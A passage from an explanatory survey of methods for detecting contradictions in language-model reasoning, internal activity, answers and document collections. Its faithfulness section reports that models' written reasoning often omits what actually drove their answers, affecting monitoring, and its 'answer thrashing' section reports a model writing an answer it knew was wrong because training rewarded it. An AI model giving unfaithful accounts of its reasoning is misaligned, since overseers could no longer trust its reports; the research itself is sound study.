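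The inconsistency score is the share of answers that the researchers had to reverse to get rid of all the loops. They used an approximate method, so the true minimum may be lower. The table gives the scores for putting three sets of 20 people or works in order of time, from the models' memory. It also includes a task in which the models had to work out how 11 people were related from ten given facts:

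| Model | Inconsistency in time order | Family-tree score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1–9.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1–13.7% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.7–14.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9–27.0% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2–56.1% | 71.6% |

Lin and colleagues call both scores inconsistency, but their formula makes the family-tree score an error rate, because the given facts determine the right answers. Some of those errors did produce contradictions. For example, DeepSeek-R1's answers made the same person a great-grandfather of one relative and a grandmother of another. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't show how current ones would perform.

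The researchers also tried two ways to repair the answers. The first finds an order that fits most of the answers and reverses those that conflict with it. The second gives each item a position on a line and adjusts the positions to reduce the number and size of the conflicts. When the researchers reversed a few randomly chosen facts about the locations of American states, the second method produced an order close to the true one.

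Both repair methods rely on most of the original answers being right. After repair, GPT-4o's answers produced a recognisable map of the United States, while the map from Qwen2-7B's answers was close to random. A model that got every pair backwards would have no loops, so it would score a perfect 0% and neither method would change its answers.

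## Signs of conflict in written reasoning and internal activity

A model can also contradict itself within a single attempt at a question. It may make a claim in one step of its reasoning trace and the opposite claim in a later one, or argue for one answer and end with another. Some conflicts never appear in the trace, so researchers also look for them in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it writes. A sign of conflict in either place may have no effect on the answer, so researchers also have to test whether it does.

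### Steps that contradict each other

Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, examined the reasoning of eight models on problems that ask for the best explanation of some evidence, such as a diagnosis or the culprit in a detective story. They looked for contradictions as follows:

1. A language model cuts the trace into steps.
2. A judge, also a language model, reads the steps in order. For each one, it checks whether a later step contradicts it.
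3. If one does, the judge checks whether the trace ever acknowledges or resolves the conflict. If not, the judge marks the earlier step as an unresolved contradiction.

The judge records a corrected step as backtracking, not as an unresolved contradiction, because the correction withdraws the earlier claim. For example, a user says she is 60, but a reasoning step uses 72. If a later step corrects the age and the reasoning starts again, the judge records backtracking. If another step uses 60 without comment, the trace contains an unresolved contradiction. Trying out an answer and rejecting it on the evidence counts as neither.

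Unresolved contradictions were more common in traces that led to wrong answers. The difference appeared in the first steps, before the models had considered the answers they would eventually give. This comparison does not show how common contradictions are. Backtracking was also more frequent in the middle of wrong traces, so it does not necessarily lead to the right answer.

The judge's accuracy is uncertain, because Salimi and colleagues checked only samples of its output and did not measure its errors systematically. Their example of an early contradiction also fits their definition poorly. In the example, a model decides that a character called Rusty stole a book, because the thief left a note in a chapter that interested Rusty. The inference is weak, but no later step contradicts it.

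The judge receives only the steps, not the original question, so it can miss a step that contradicts the facts in the question unless another step repeats those facts.

### Reasoning that points to a different answer

In a detective story from the same study, GPT-5.6-Luna's answer clearly doesn't match its reasoning. Someone has killed a customer in a department store's fitting room. In its trace, the model notes that Justin Tanner entered the fitting room at 10:45 and left at 11:04, and calls him "a likely suspect". It mentions another customer, Ed Puckett, only in passing, yet it answers that Ed is the culprit. The correct answer was Justin. A user who read the trace would expect a different answer, though this is not a strict contradiction, because the model never concludes in the trace that Justin did it.

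The mismatch can also occur when the answer is right. In a murder mystery, the last step of Gemini 3.8 Flash's trace is about one suspect, Homer, but the model correctly names the other, Clara. The story contradicts itself, describing Homer first as a janitor and later as a financial adviser. The model mentions this discrepancy in its trace, but the judge scored that step as harmful because it scores each step by whether it leads towards the correct answer. A high score for useful reasoning therefore does not show that a model is good at noticing contradictions.

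Such mismatches may occur because the model settles on its answer before it starts to reason. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested this by cutting off each reasoning trace at eleven points, from the beginning to the end. At each point, they asked the model for its answer several times and recorded how often the answers matched the final one. If the match rate rises gradually, the reasoning probably contributes to the answer. If the rate is high from the start, they call the model prematurely confident.

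They applied this test to two 32-billion-parameter models and used an AI monitor to look for flaws in the reasoning. On commonsense questions, prematurely confident responses averaged 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 for the others. On science, law and story problems, prematurely confident responses had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many flaws as the others. A model may also be confident early because a question is easy, but the pattern held among correct answers too. Among correct answers to the commonsense questions, 12.5% of the prematurely confident responses had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the rest.

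The most common flaw was a final answer that conflicted with the reasoning before it. In the paper's example, the question is which idea James might *not* like, given that he thinks of criminal justice as a computer program. The model's reasoning is that he would probably favour option D, "control model", and its answer is option A, "manual". This answer is consistent with the reasoning, because D is the wrong choice if James would like it, but Gai and colleagues describe it as the opposite of what the reasoning suggests.

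This example suggests that the monitor can flag consistent reasoning as contradictory. Its counts are also hard to interpret. Prematurely confident responses to the law questions averaged 2.43 flaws of this kind, although each response has only one final answer, so the monitor must also have counted other unsupported conclusions.

### Contradictions in the final answer

A contradiction in the trace may never reach the user. Wang and colleagues looked only at the final answers to their questions about images, using the conditions for a hard contradiction described earlier. They tested 25 models with reasoning switched on and off, on 2,415 prompts. On average, 2.74% of the answers contained a contradiction, but the rate varied widely:

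| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.83% | 1.08% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.62% | 3.11% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 1.25% | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37% | 1.09% |

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, accounts for nearly half of the total. Without it, the average is about 1.6%. Reasoning reduced contradictions for most models, but not for Qwen3.5-0.8B or Kimi-K2.5.

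These rates do not measure how often users encounter contradictions. The researchers chose prompts that tend to provoke failures, which raises the rates. But when a model's reasoning leaked into its answer, they counted contradictions in that reasoning as a different kind of failure, which lowers the rates.

Only about 54% of the contradictions the judge flagged were real in a separate set of 2,500 responses that people had labelled. Real contradictions are probably rarer in the strongest models' answers, so most of the judge's flags there could be false.

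### Which of two conflicting statements decides the answer

Contradictions seem to be much more common in reasoning traces than in final answers. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies four open-weight models that answer questions about images. These models often return to the image while reasoning and describe it again. In one trace, the model first writes, correctly, that a beach sign points left, but later writes that all the signs point right. Its answer follows the second description.

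In 42% of the samples, the trace contained at least one pair of conflicting descriptions (called clues). This excludes clues the model explicitly withdrew and possibilities it only considered. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the conflicts from the text, and human annotators agreed with its judgement on 98.7% of the 800 traces they checked. Looking again did not make the clues more accurate. From one look to the next, 4.2% of clues changed from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right.

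When a wrong clue followed a correct one, the final answer matched the wrong clue 68.9% of the time and the correct one 24.6%. This does not prove that order matters, because the later clue may reflect an answer the model already favoured. Ma and colleagues therefore took two conflicting clues from each trace and added them to its end in both orders. In some runs, they also added a sentence that pointed out the conflict and named the object and detail in dispute, without indicating which clue was right.

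| Clues added at the end | Accuracy | Accuracy with the conflict pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| Right clue, then wrong clue | 20.9% | 66.6% |
| Wrong clue, then right clue | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| Right clue, then unrelated clue | 89.4% | Not tested |
| Wrong clue, then unrelated clue | 13.9% | Not tested |

The first two rows contain the same information, so the 62-point difference comes from the order. The last two rows show that the models could use the earlier clue when the later clue did not contradict it.

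Pointing out the conflict barely changed accuracy when the right clue came last, so it did not just make the models switch from one clue to the other. The order of the clues still mattered, with accuracy 15 points lower when the wrong clue came last.

Adding the same sentence to the original traces with conflicts raised accuracy by 9.5 points on average. The researchers then built a system called PINC to find the conflicts automatically. It holds back the final answer while one small model looks for conflicting sentences and another identifies what the conflict is about. If they find a conflict, PINC points it out to the original model, which then continues reasoning.

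PINC raised accuracy by 8.4 points on the samples with conflicting clues. A generic reminder to check again on every question helped less on these samples and slightly lowered accuracy on the others. An accurate detector is therefore better than reminding the model every time.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The text of a trace can influence the answer without giving the real reason for it. For example, when a document contradicts a model's memory, the trace may explain why the document is reliable even though something else determined which of the two the model relied on. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

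*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions, each with a document that gave a wrong answer. One prompt came after the model had answered and presented the document as a source the user had found. Another told the model to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases involving obscure facts, the same model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

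Jeripity Venkata tested whether the reasoning changed along with the answer by removing phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then measuring how similar the remaining texts were in meaning. Reasoning for opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, which is 96% of the 0.817 average for reasoning that led to the same answer. Reasoning about different questions had an average similarity of 0.140.

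One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the false document called a politician. In both responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki was an astronomer, helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It accepted the document in one response and rejected it in the other.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the written argument is the wrong thing to read when monitoring a model. The evidence is weaker than the 96% suggests, because two texts about the same person will repeat the same facts, and the removed phrases are where a model would say which source it trusted. The reasoning in the Seki example also differs in an important way, because when the model accepted the document, it suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician.

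The results also varied by model. GPT-4o's reasoning changed noticeably when its answer did, although there were only 12 such cases. In the three models that provided their internal reasoning as well as an explanation in their answer, the internal reasoning differed more between opposite choices (similarity of 0.709) than the explanations did (0.787). Most of this gap came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

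The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For obscure facts, they tended to give higher ratings when they had already known the answer, but prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. A user therefore could not rely on the rating to decide whether the model or the document was right.

One stronger test of faithfulness is to start with a known influence and check whether the model mentions it. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2026 study by Yüksel and colleagues in which models acknowledged such influences in 87.5% of their internal reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. Another is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes, as Ma and colleagues did when they reversed the order of the clues. Jeripity Venkata's comparison uses neither test, so it cannot show what caused the models' choices.

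### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), its report on the model's testing, describes a more extreme mismatch called "answer thrashing". During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer to a problem but kept writing another. In one case, its reasoning repeatedly arrived at 24, the correct answer, but it kept writing 48 and noting that this was a mistake. The training process had wrongly rewarded 48, which probably explains why the model kept writing it.

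Anthropic also examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers label according to the text that triggers them. A feature associated with panic and anxiety was active in these episodes, and the traces contained expressions of distress. The label is based on the triggering text, so it does not show that the model felt anything.

In these cases, the model explicitly describes the contradiction in its trace but fails to resolve it, so a program that reads the text could flag it.

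### How a probe works

Detecting a conflict that the trace leaves out requires a different method. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers call this list a hidden state. From hidden states, a probe can try to predict whether a statement conflicts with the model's memory. Building one takes four steps:

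1. Collect statements and label each one as agreeing or conflicting with the model's memory.
2. Run them through the model without changing its parameters, and save the hidden states from one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number a weight and adds up the results.
4. Test the probe on statements it has not seen, preferably from a different source, in case it has learned cues that are specific to the training set.

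*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses this method for retrieved documents. The researchers trained their probe on pairs of facts from a dataset made for editing models' knowledge. Each pair contains an original fact, which should match the model's memory, and an altered version, which should conflict with it. When they plotted the hidden states, the two kinds of fact formed separate clusters. The separation was generally larger in deeper layers, and adding irrelevant passages made it less clear.

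Such a probe may not be detecting conflict itself. The altered facts are also false and probably less familiar to the model, so it may be responding to either of those properties instead.

The full system, ProbeRAG, marks the statements that the probe flags and trains the model to pay more attention to them. On a test with altered documents, this raised the share of exact matches from 49.0% to 91.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the test counts an answer as correct if it follows the altered document. If a retrieved document were wrong, the same behaviour would lead the model to adopt its error. The score also reflects both the probe and the extra training, so it does not measure how well the probe detects conflicts.

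### Conflicts that become active during reasoning

A conflict in the input may never affect the reasoning. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a conflict "objective" if it exists between the image, the text and the model's memory, whatever the model does with it. They call it "effective" at a particular step if the model relies on incompatible information there. For example, a picture of a blue banana conflicts with the memory that bananas are yellow. The conflict becomes effective only if the model draws on both colours in its reasoning.

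The researchers tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on inputs that each contained one conflict, and collected about 7,500 traces. The conflict became effective in 78% to 90% of the traces, depending on the model. A language model labelled the passages where this happened, and the researchers trained probes to recognise them from the hidden states.

The probes' accuracy depended heavily on whether the researchers scored single tokens or whole passages. When scored on single tokens, a probe missed 46.6% of the tokens in conflict passages and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Only about 4% to 7% of all tokens were in conflict passages, so at these rates roughly one in four or five flagged tokens would be correct.

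Many tokens in a passage about a conflict are ordinary words that show little sign of it. The researchers therefore also gave each passage the score of its highest-scoring token. On this measure, the linear probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. At a false-flag rate of 10%, they detected 77% to 98% of the passages about a conflict, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. More complex probes did about equally well, which suggests the hidden states carry the information in a simple form. The signal was clearest in the middle-to-late layers.

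These results are promising but limited in two ways. Every input contained a conflict, so the experiment didn't measure how often the probes wrongly flag ordinary questions. The labels also came from text the models wrote, which means the probes learned to predict what a reader of the trace would notice. Tang and colleagues did not show that the probes can detect conflicts missing from the trace, so their results can't settle Kurfalı's question of whether a model that omits a conflict ever registered it.

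### Whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that information about a conflict is present in the model's internal activity. It does not show that the model uses that information to choose its answer. To find out, researchers change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes. They can do this in several ways:

- **Steering** adds a chosen pattern to a hidden state.
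- **Ablation** sets the output of one component to zero.
- **Activation patching** replaces a component's output with the output it gave in a different run.

Tang and colleagues got mixed results from steering. In one of the 7-billion-parameter models, steering lowered the conflict rate from 0.10 to 0.07 when the image and text disagreed, but raised it from 0.15 to 0.20 when the text disagreed with the model's memory. Steering towards the more reliable source worked better than steering towards the other.

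Using the probe to help choose each next word was more effective, cutting the same model's conflict rate from 0.10 to 0.02 when the image and text disagreed. Across the study, it also reduced obvious errors by about 30%, according to a separate AI judge. The probe may therefore be useful, but these results do not show that the model itself uses the signal, because the probe influences word choice from outside the model.

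### Conflicts within model memory

Patching has produced clearer evidence about conflicts between two facts in a model's memory. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou continued training four small models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as which university they attended. The researchers also trained a clean version of each model on only one biography per person.

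They then gave the models sentences to complete, such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", and used a method called the logit lens to estimate the most probable next word at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, the predictions of the clean and conflicted versions became more certain at the same rate until layer 40 of 48. After that, the clean version's predictions kept becoming more certain, while the conflicted version's became less certain as the competing university gained probability. The other three models showed a similar pattern in their last layers.

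The researchers next replaced the output of one attention layer in the conflicted model with that layer's output from the clean model. Attention layers combine information from different parts of the text. With the best layer for each model, this changed the answer from the second university or company to the first in 21% to 67% of cases. On a dataset of facts about real people and events, the range was 14% to 43%.

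Each attention layer contains many smaller components called heads. Patching 30 heads chosen from different layers worked better, changing between 68% and 98% of answers about invented people and between 35% and 61% of answers about real subjects. Patching randomly chosen heads had less effect on answers about real subjects, so the selected heads influence the answer.

This influence does not prove that those heads detect a conflict. The clean model has only one of the two facts, so patching may just transfer that fact. The researchers also looked for heads that mattered in at least half of all conflicts, because such heads could be a general mechanism for handling conflicts. Patching them changed at most 52% of answers about invented people and 29% of answers about real subjects.

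They conclude that each fact probably has its own pathway and that the stronger signal determines the answer. Their search was too coarse to rule out a general mechanism. If no general mechanism exists, a developer could not detect every memory conflict by monitoring the same few heads.

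## Tests of detectors for documents and answers

A probe works only for someone with access to a model's internal activity. A detector that reads text can check anything written, including a company's policies or a commercial chatbot's answer. Most of these detectors follow the same sequence:

1. Split the text into claims that can each be true or false.
2. Select the pairs worth comparing, because the number of possible pairs grows so quickly.
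3. Label each pair as supporting, contradicting or unrelated, using an entailment classifier or a language model.
4. Combine the labels into a verdict on a claim, an answer or a whole collection.

Every step can introduce errors. Splitting "adults need 600 IU, or 800 IU after 70" into two claims may lose the age condition that makes both true. If step 2 drops a contradictory pair, no later step can recover it. Step 4 can turn a low error rate per pair into a high error rate per document. If a detector mislabels 1% of harmless pairs as contradictory and flags every document with at least one such pair, it will wrongly flag about 40% of clean documents with 50 pairs each, assuming the mistakes are independent.

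### ConflictScore

Some metrics for checking answers, such as FActScore, treat all the retrieved documents as one source. A claim counts as supported if any document supports it, even if several others contradict it.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare each claim with each document separately. A language model labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim has a conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The labels then produce two scores:

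- **CS-C** is the share of claims that have a conflict.
- **CS-R** is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that support or contradict the claim, averaged over all claims.

Take an answer with three claims and a search that returned four pages (the counts are invented):

| Claim | Pages that support it | Pages that contradict it | Conflict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The allowance at 60 is 600 IU | 3 | 1 | Yes | 1/4 = 0.25 |
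| Vitamin D helps the body absorb calcium | 2 | 0 | No | 0/2 = 0 |
| Supplements prevent fractures | 1 | 2 | Yes | 2/3 = 0.67 |

CS-C is 2/3, or 0.67. CS-R is (0.25 + 0 + 0.67)/3, or about 0.31. A metric that pools the pages would give this answer a perfect score, because every claim has some support.

Lower scores are better, and an answer can lower them by acknowledging that its sources disagree. A page counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so all four pages support "Most pages give 600 IU, but one gives 400" and none conflict with it. The scores therefore depend on whether the answer commits to one side, as well as on whether its sources disagree.

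Liu, Halfaker and colleagues tested the labelling step on ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 cases they combined from five existing datasets. Each case has one claim and several documents, and 1,280 of the claims have a conflict. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, precision was 0.98 and the detection rate was 0.90. These figures don't measure how well the system splits a whole answer into claims, because each case has only one claim.

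The labeller wrongly flagged only 2.3% of conflict-free claims overall, but this false-flag rate depended heavily on the documents. It was 16% (13 of 79 claims) in the dataset of real web pages about contentious questions and 1% (10 of 934) in the other four datasets. Each conflict-free case in those four consists of one supporting document and two random documents from other questions, and the random ones are easy to dismiss as irrelevant. On the real web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a false-flag rate of 29%.

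The researchers inspected 50 of the roughly 150 errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the datasets. For example, a passage about sports that applied to join the Olympics in 2008 is labeled as support for the claim that surfing will join. In another 11 cases, a single document contained arguments for both sides. The detector's score may therefore be too low. But the researchers inspected only cases where the detector disagreed with the label, so they would not have found faulty labels that matched its mistakes and raised its score.

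They also scored reports that models wrote from conflicting web pages on 100 topics. GPT-5.4-mini's average CS-C was 0.51 with no instructions about conflicts and 0.50 with detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts. Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.54 to 0.56. The metric may partly explain why the instructions changed the scores so little. If a report includes the sentence "A gives 400 IU and B gives 600", the system may split it into two claims, each of which another page contradicts. The report would then get a worse score for including something readers would find useful.

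### Contradictions between an organisation's rules

ConflictScore starts with a claim and a few documents, but in a collection of policies, nobody knows in advance which clauses to compare. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 documents from a local government, mostly human resources policies. Their 1,755 clauses form more than 1.5 million pairs.

They count two clauses as contradictory if both apply to some situation and no course of action can satisfy both. A leave rule for lecturers and a stricter one for temporary staff don't contradict each other, because they never apply to the same person.

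CLASH has two stages. The first finds candidates:

1. A language model writes a sentence for each clause that explains what the clause does and whom it covers. For "The supervisor shall approve all requests", the sentence might specify that the requests are for holiday leave.
2. The system converts each clause and its added sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the clauses with the most similar lists.
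3. A language model invents a clause that would contradict the original. Real clauses that resemble the invented one move up the ranking, and the system keeps the top 25.
4. A small language model screens the resulting pairs, about 31,000 for the local government, and keeps any that might be contradictory.

In the second stage, a stronger model rereads each remaining pair together with the five clauses before and after each clause.

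The researchers tested the system on contradictions that they had planted in the local government's policies and in 43 regulations and policies from the University of South Florida:

| Documents | Second-stage method | Planted contradictions found | False flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | Entailment classifier | 62 of 100 | 41 | 0.611 |
| Local government | GPT-5.1, clauses only | 81 of 100 | 29 | 0.771 |
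| Local government | GPT-5.1, with surrounding clauses | 76 of 100 | 5 | 0.840 |
| University | Entailment classifier | 38 of 50 | 74 | 0.469 |
| University | GPT-5.1, clauses only | 43 of 50 | 29 | 0.705 |
| University | GPT-5.1, with surrounding clauses | 43 of 50 | 6 | 0.869 |

On a third collection, of 52 confidentiality agreements, the best model reached an F1 of 0.921. Human annotators had labelled the contradictions in this collection, which were between real clauses and standard legal statements.

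According to the paper's abstract, entailment classifiers and whole-document prompts reached an F1 of at most 0.340. The classifiers scored that low only on the confidentiality agreements. In the table, they did considerably better on the policies, where CLASH's first stage also helped the classifier by choosing the pairs beforehand.

With the whole-document prompts, a model was told to find every contradiction within one policy. It found more than 90% of them, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions it flagged were real, giving an F1 of 0.201 to 0.232. CLASH had an F1 of 0.640 to 0.809 on the same contradictions.

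Surrounding text helped because policies often state a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next. A model given only the general rule may wrongly report that it contradicts a clause elsewhere. The surrounding text can also show that two rules cover different groups of staff. Giving the model search tools instead was less effective, with F1 scores of 0.690 and 0.731 on the two sets of policies.

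The added sentences in the first stage had a less consistent effect. They raised the share of contradictions that appeared among the top 20 matches from 74% to 98% for the university, but only from 80% to 81% for the local government.

The system was weaker at finding contradictions between documents. In the local government's policies, the models found 82% to 94% of the planted contradictions within one document, but only 55% to 59% of those between two. The precision figures may be too high, because the researchers did not count it as a false flag when a model matched a planted clause with an unrelated real one. They treated these matches as a side effect of planting.

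They then looked for contradictions that were already in the originals. Four models voted on the candidates, and the researchers checked the most promising ones by hand. They confirmed none in the local government's policies, three in the university's and two in the US Defense Department's rules for civilian staff:

- Two university policies require different forms for reporting discrimination.
- One university regulation denies employees without permanent status the right to file a grievance over dismissal, while another lets them file one if the university has misapplied a regulation.
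- One university regulation requires employees to be "in pay status" to receive any pay rise, but also promises people returning from unpaid leave the rises they missed.
- Two volumes of the Defense Department's rules set different performance ratings for a bonus.
- One volume puts people on a re-employment list ahead of military spouses in hiring, while another requires managers to choose the spouse if he or she is among the best-qualified candidates.

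The pay rule may not be a strict contradiction, because someone who has returned from leave is in pay status again. Nobody knows how many real contradictions CLASH missed, because there is no complete list of them.

Entailment classifiers may still be useful for selecting pairs to check, even if they are poor at making the final judgement. Nakashima, Tamiya and Kakizaki (2026), of NEC, tested this on 250 database records and 250 altered copies that contradicted them. They used a classifier to discard unlikely pairs before GPT-4o-mini judged the rest. This cut the text that GPT-4o-mini processed to 64–69% of the original amount. In the version that compared each record with its five nearest neighbours, precision rose from 0.35 to 0.43, while the detection rate fell from 0.95 to 0.90.

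### Contradictions within one long document

With a single document, a detector can skip the selection of pairs and have a language model read the whole text. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* introduces a method called redact-and-retry:

1. Ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and, if so, to quote the sentences involved.
2. If it answers yes, delete those sentences and ask again.
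3. Repeat until it answers no.
4. Give the model all the quoted sentences and ask it to keep only the inconsistent ones.

The researchers tested the method on *ContraDoc*, which has 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without. With the method, GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence in 57.1% of the contradictory documents, compared with 53.6% when asked only once. Llama 3.2 90B did slightly worse with the method, at 40.8%, down from 41.2% when asked once.

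Redact-and-retry doesn't change the verdict on whether the document contains a contradiction, because that comes from the first question. GPT-4o detected 76.3% of the contradictory documents but wrongly flagged 39.9% of the others. The researchers improved this verdict with a simpler method, asking GPT-4o to review its answer and change it unless it was very confident. This lowered the false-flag rate to 14.4% but also lowered the detection rate to 67.0%.

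A model that finds one contradiction in a text may miss others. In one test, researchers joined pairs of contradictory documents, so each new text contained two planted sentences. Even with quotations pooled from several runs, GPT-4o identified both sentences in only about 5% of the texts.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, trained small models to consider more of the sentences in a document. They had noticed that a model often considers only some sentences, and different ones each time, so its verdict changes between runs. They numbered the sentences and first trained the models on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for a correct verdict and evidence, for the right format, and for the share of sentences their reasoning covered.

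For Llama-3.1-8B, coverage was 84.9% after the full training and 24.5% after the first stage alone. An answer about a contradictory document counted as correct only if it was "yes" and identified the contradiction. By this measure, accuracy on *ContraDoc* rose from 38.5% to 51.1%. Consistency, the share of documents on which two runs were both right or both wrong, rose from 59.6% to 76.2%.

However, a model that always answered "no contradiction" would be 49.6% accurate on this dataset. The trained model's precision and detection rate imply that it wrongly flagged about 43% of the documents without contradictions. Training made the model more thorough and consistent, but not accurate enough to use on its own.

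### Decision models as judges

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested five decision models, which choose between fixed labels instead of writing text. They compared these with GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary language model, which they asked for a verdict without an explanation. The tests included all 891 *ContraDoc* documents and 755 chains of reasoning, of which 89 contained a contradiction:

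| Model | Documents: detection rate | Documents: false-flag rate | Reasoning: detection rate | Reasoning: false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 69% | 13% | 37% | 7% |
| Perplexity Decider | 55% | 5% | 42% | 7% |
| Jev | 51% | 14% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 44% | 8% | 30% | 8% |
| Clef | 27% | 1% | 38% | 9% |
| d1 | 19% | 2% | 24% | 4% |

GPT-6 Sol found the most contradictions in documents. Perplexity Decider missed more but raised fewer false alarms, and it cost less than 1% as much to run. GPT-6 Sol's results were close to those of the much older GPT-4o after GPT-4o had reviewed its own answer, though the prompts differed.

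Every model missed more than half of the contradictions in reasoning. Because these contradictions were rare, only about 40% of the ones GPT-6 Sol flagged were real. The reasoning labels include some incoherent steps that are not strict contradictions, which may explain some of the misses.

Consulting a second decision model when the first was unsure did not improve results on contradictions, though it did on some other kinds of error. Across all the kinds of error in the study, GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its mistakes while reporting at least 90% confidence.

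Perplexity Decider found 91% of the contradictions created by inserting a sentence into a document, but only 32% of those created by replacing one. This is probably because an inserted sentence often contradicts an original sentence that is still there, whereas a replacement removes the original and leaves only a subtler conflict with the rest of the text.

### How often conflicts occur naturally

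In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) estimated how often search results disagree. They took about 1,500 questions that an earlier dataset had labelled as unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. Annotators found that the results gave more than one possible answer for about 25% of the questions. For example, results for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album pointed to 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

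The *ConflictScore* paper cites this figure as the share of questions with "contradictory evidence", but the original definition is looser and counts any two different answers as a conflict, even if an entailment classifier would label the texts neutral. Some of the disagreement about Lamar may depend on what counts as an album. Only one annotator judged each question. One of the researchers checked 50 questions and found moderate to good agreement (a kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

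A majority vote would not settle many of these conflicts, because at least half of the results supported the same answer for only 29% of the questions with conflicting results.

Strict contradictions are much rarer than other inconsistencies. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared two answers that Google showed on the same page, one written by AI and one taken from a website. Of 322 searches about baby care and pregnancy, 32.3% produced inconsistent answers. The two answers gave different numbers in 18.7% of searches and had other mismatches, such as different conditions, in 11.8%. One answer amounted to "yes" and the other to "no" in only 1.8% of searches.

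*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier estimate that 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict other information there. The researchers sampled 700 facts and had an AI system search the rest of Wikipedia for contradictions. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them. The true rate may be higher, because the system could have missed some. In a larger collection of real contradictions, more than half involved numbers, and many of those numbers differed by one, such as dates a year apart.

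### Planted and natural conflicts

Most test collections rely on planted conflicts. A review cited by Sami and colleagues found that 87% of the cases in studies of conflicting regulations were artificial. Khatri and colleagues had too few natural cases of misinformation to test detection, so they planted false sources. The decision models' labels identified these sources less reliably than Gemini's labels did, but the decision models' probabilities still helped to separate false sources from clean ones.

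Two direct comparisons suggest that some results carry over from artificial to natural conflicts. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) found that five models recognised both kinds about equally well, with a difference of 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it used only 27 natural conflicts, and its equivalence test allowed a difference of up to 0.2.

*eTracer* (2026) tested a detector that found 18 of 24 natural contradictions. A version trained only on artificial contradictions also found 18, while a model that saw each pair of sentences without context found one. This suggests that artificial examples are useful for training. With so few cases, the true detection rate of either version could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 90%.

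A detector's score on planted contradictions can be a poor guide to how well it finds natural ones. Perplexity Decider's detection rate depended on whether the researchers had inserted or replaced a sentence, and natural contradictions may not resemble either kind of edit. Real documents also differ in date, scope and definition, which makes it harder to tell when they don't conflict. On the real contradictions from Wikipedia, the best automatic system that Semnani and colleagues tested had an AUROC of only 0.751.

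Precision also drops when conflicts are rarer. On the real web pages in ConflictBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 94% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 16% of conflict-free claims. Because 82% of the claims had a conflict, 96% of its flags were right. At the same detection and false-flag rates, about 65% of its flags would be right if a quarter of claims had a conflict, and about 16% if 3.3% did.

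## Contradictory evidence in medical answers

Two medical sources can disagree without either being wrong. Guidelines change, as the vitamin D figures did, and two trials of the same drug can reach opposite conclusions because they tested it differently. *Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale* (Lan, Menke and colleagues, 2026) collected 542 pairs of conflicting claims from the abstracts of randomised trials. The trials measured different outcomes in 64.0% of the pairs, studied different groups of patients in 51.3%, and used different doses or lengths of treatment in 35.6%. Three-quarters of the pairs involved more than one difference.

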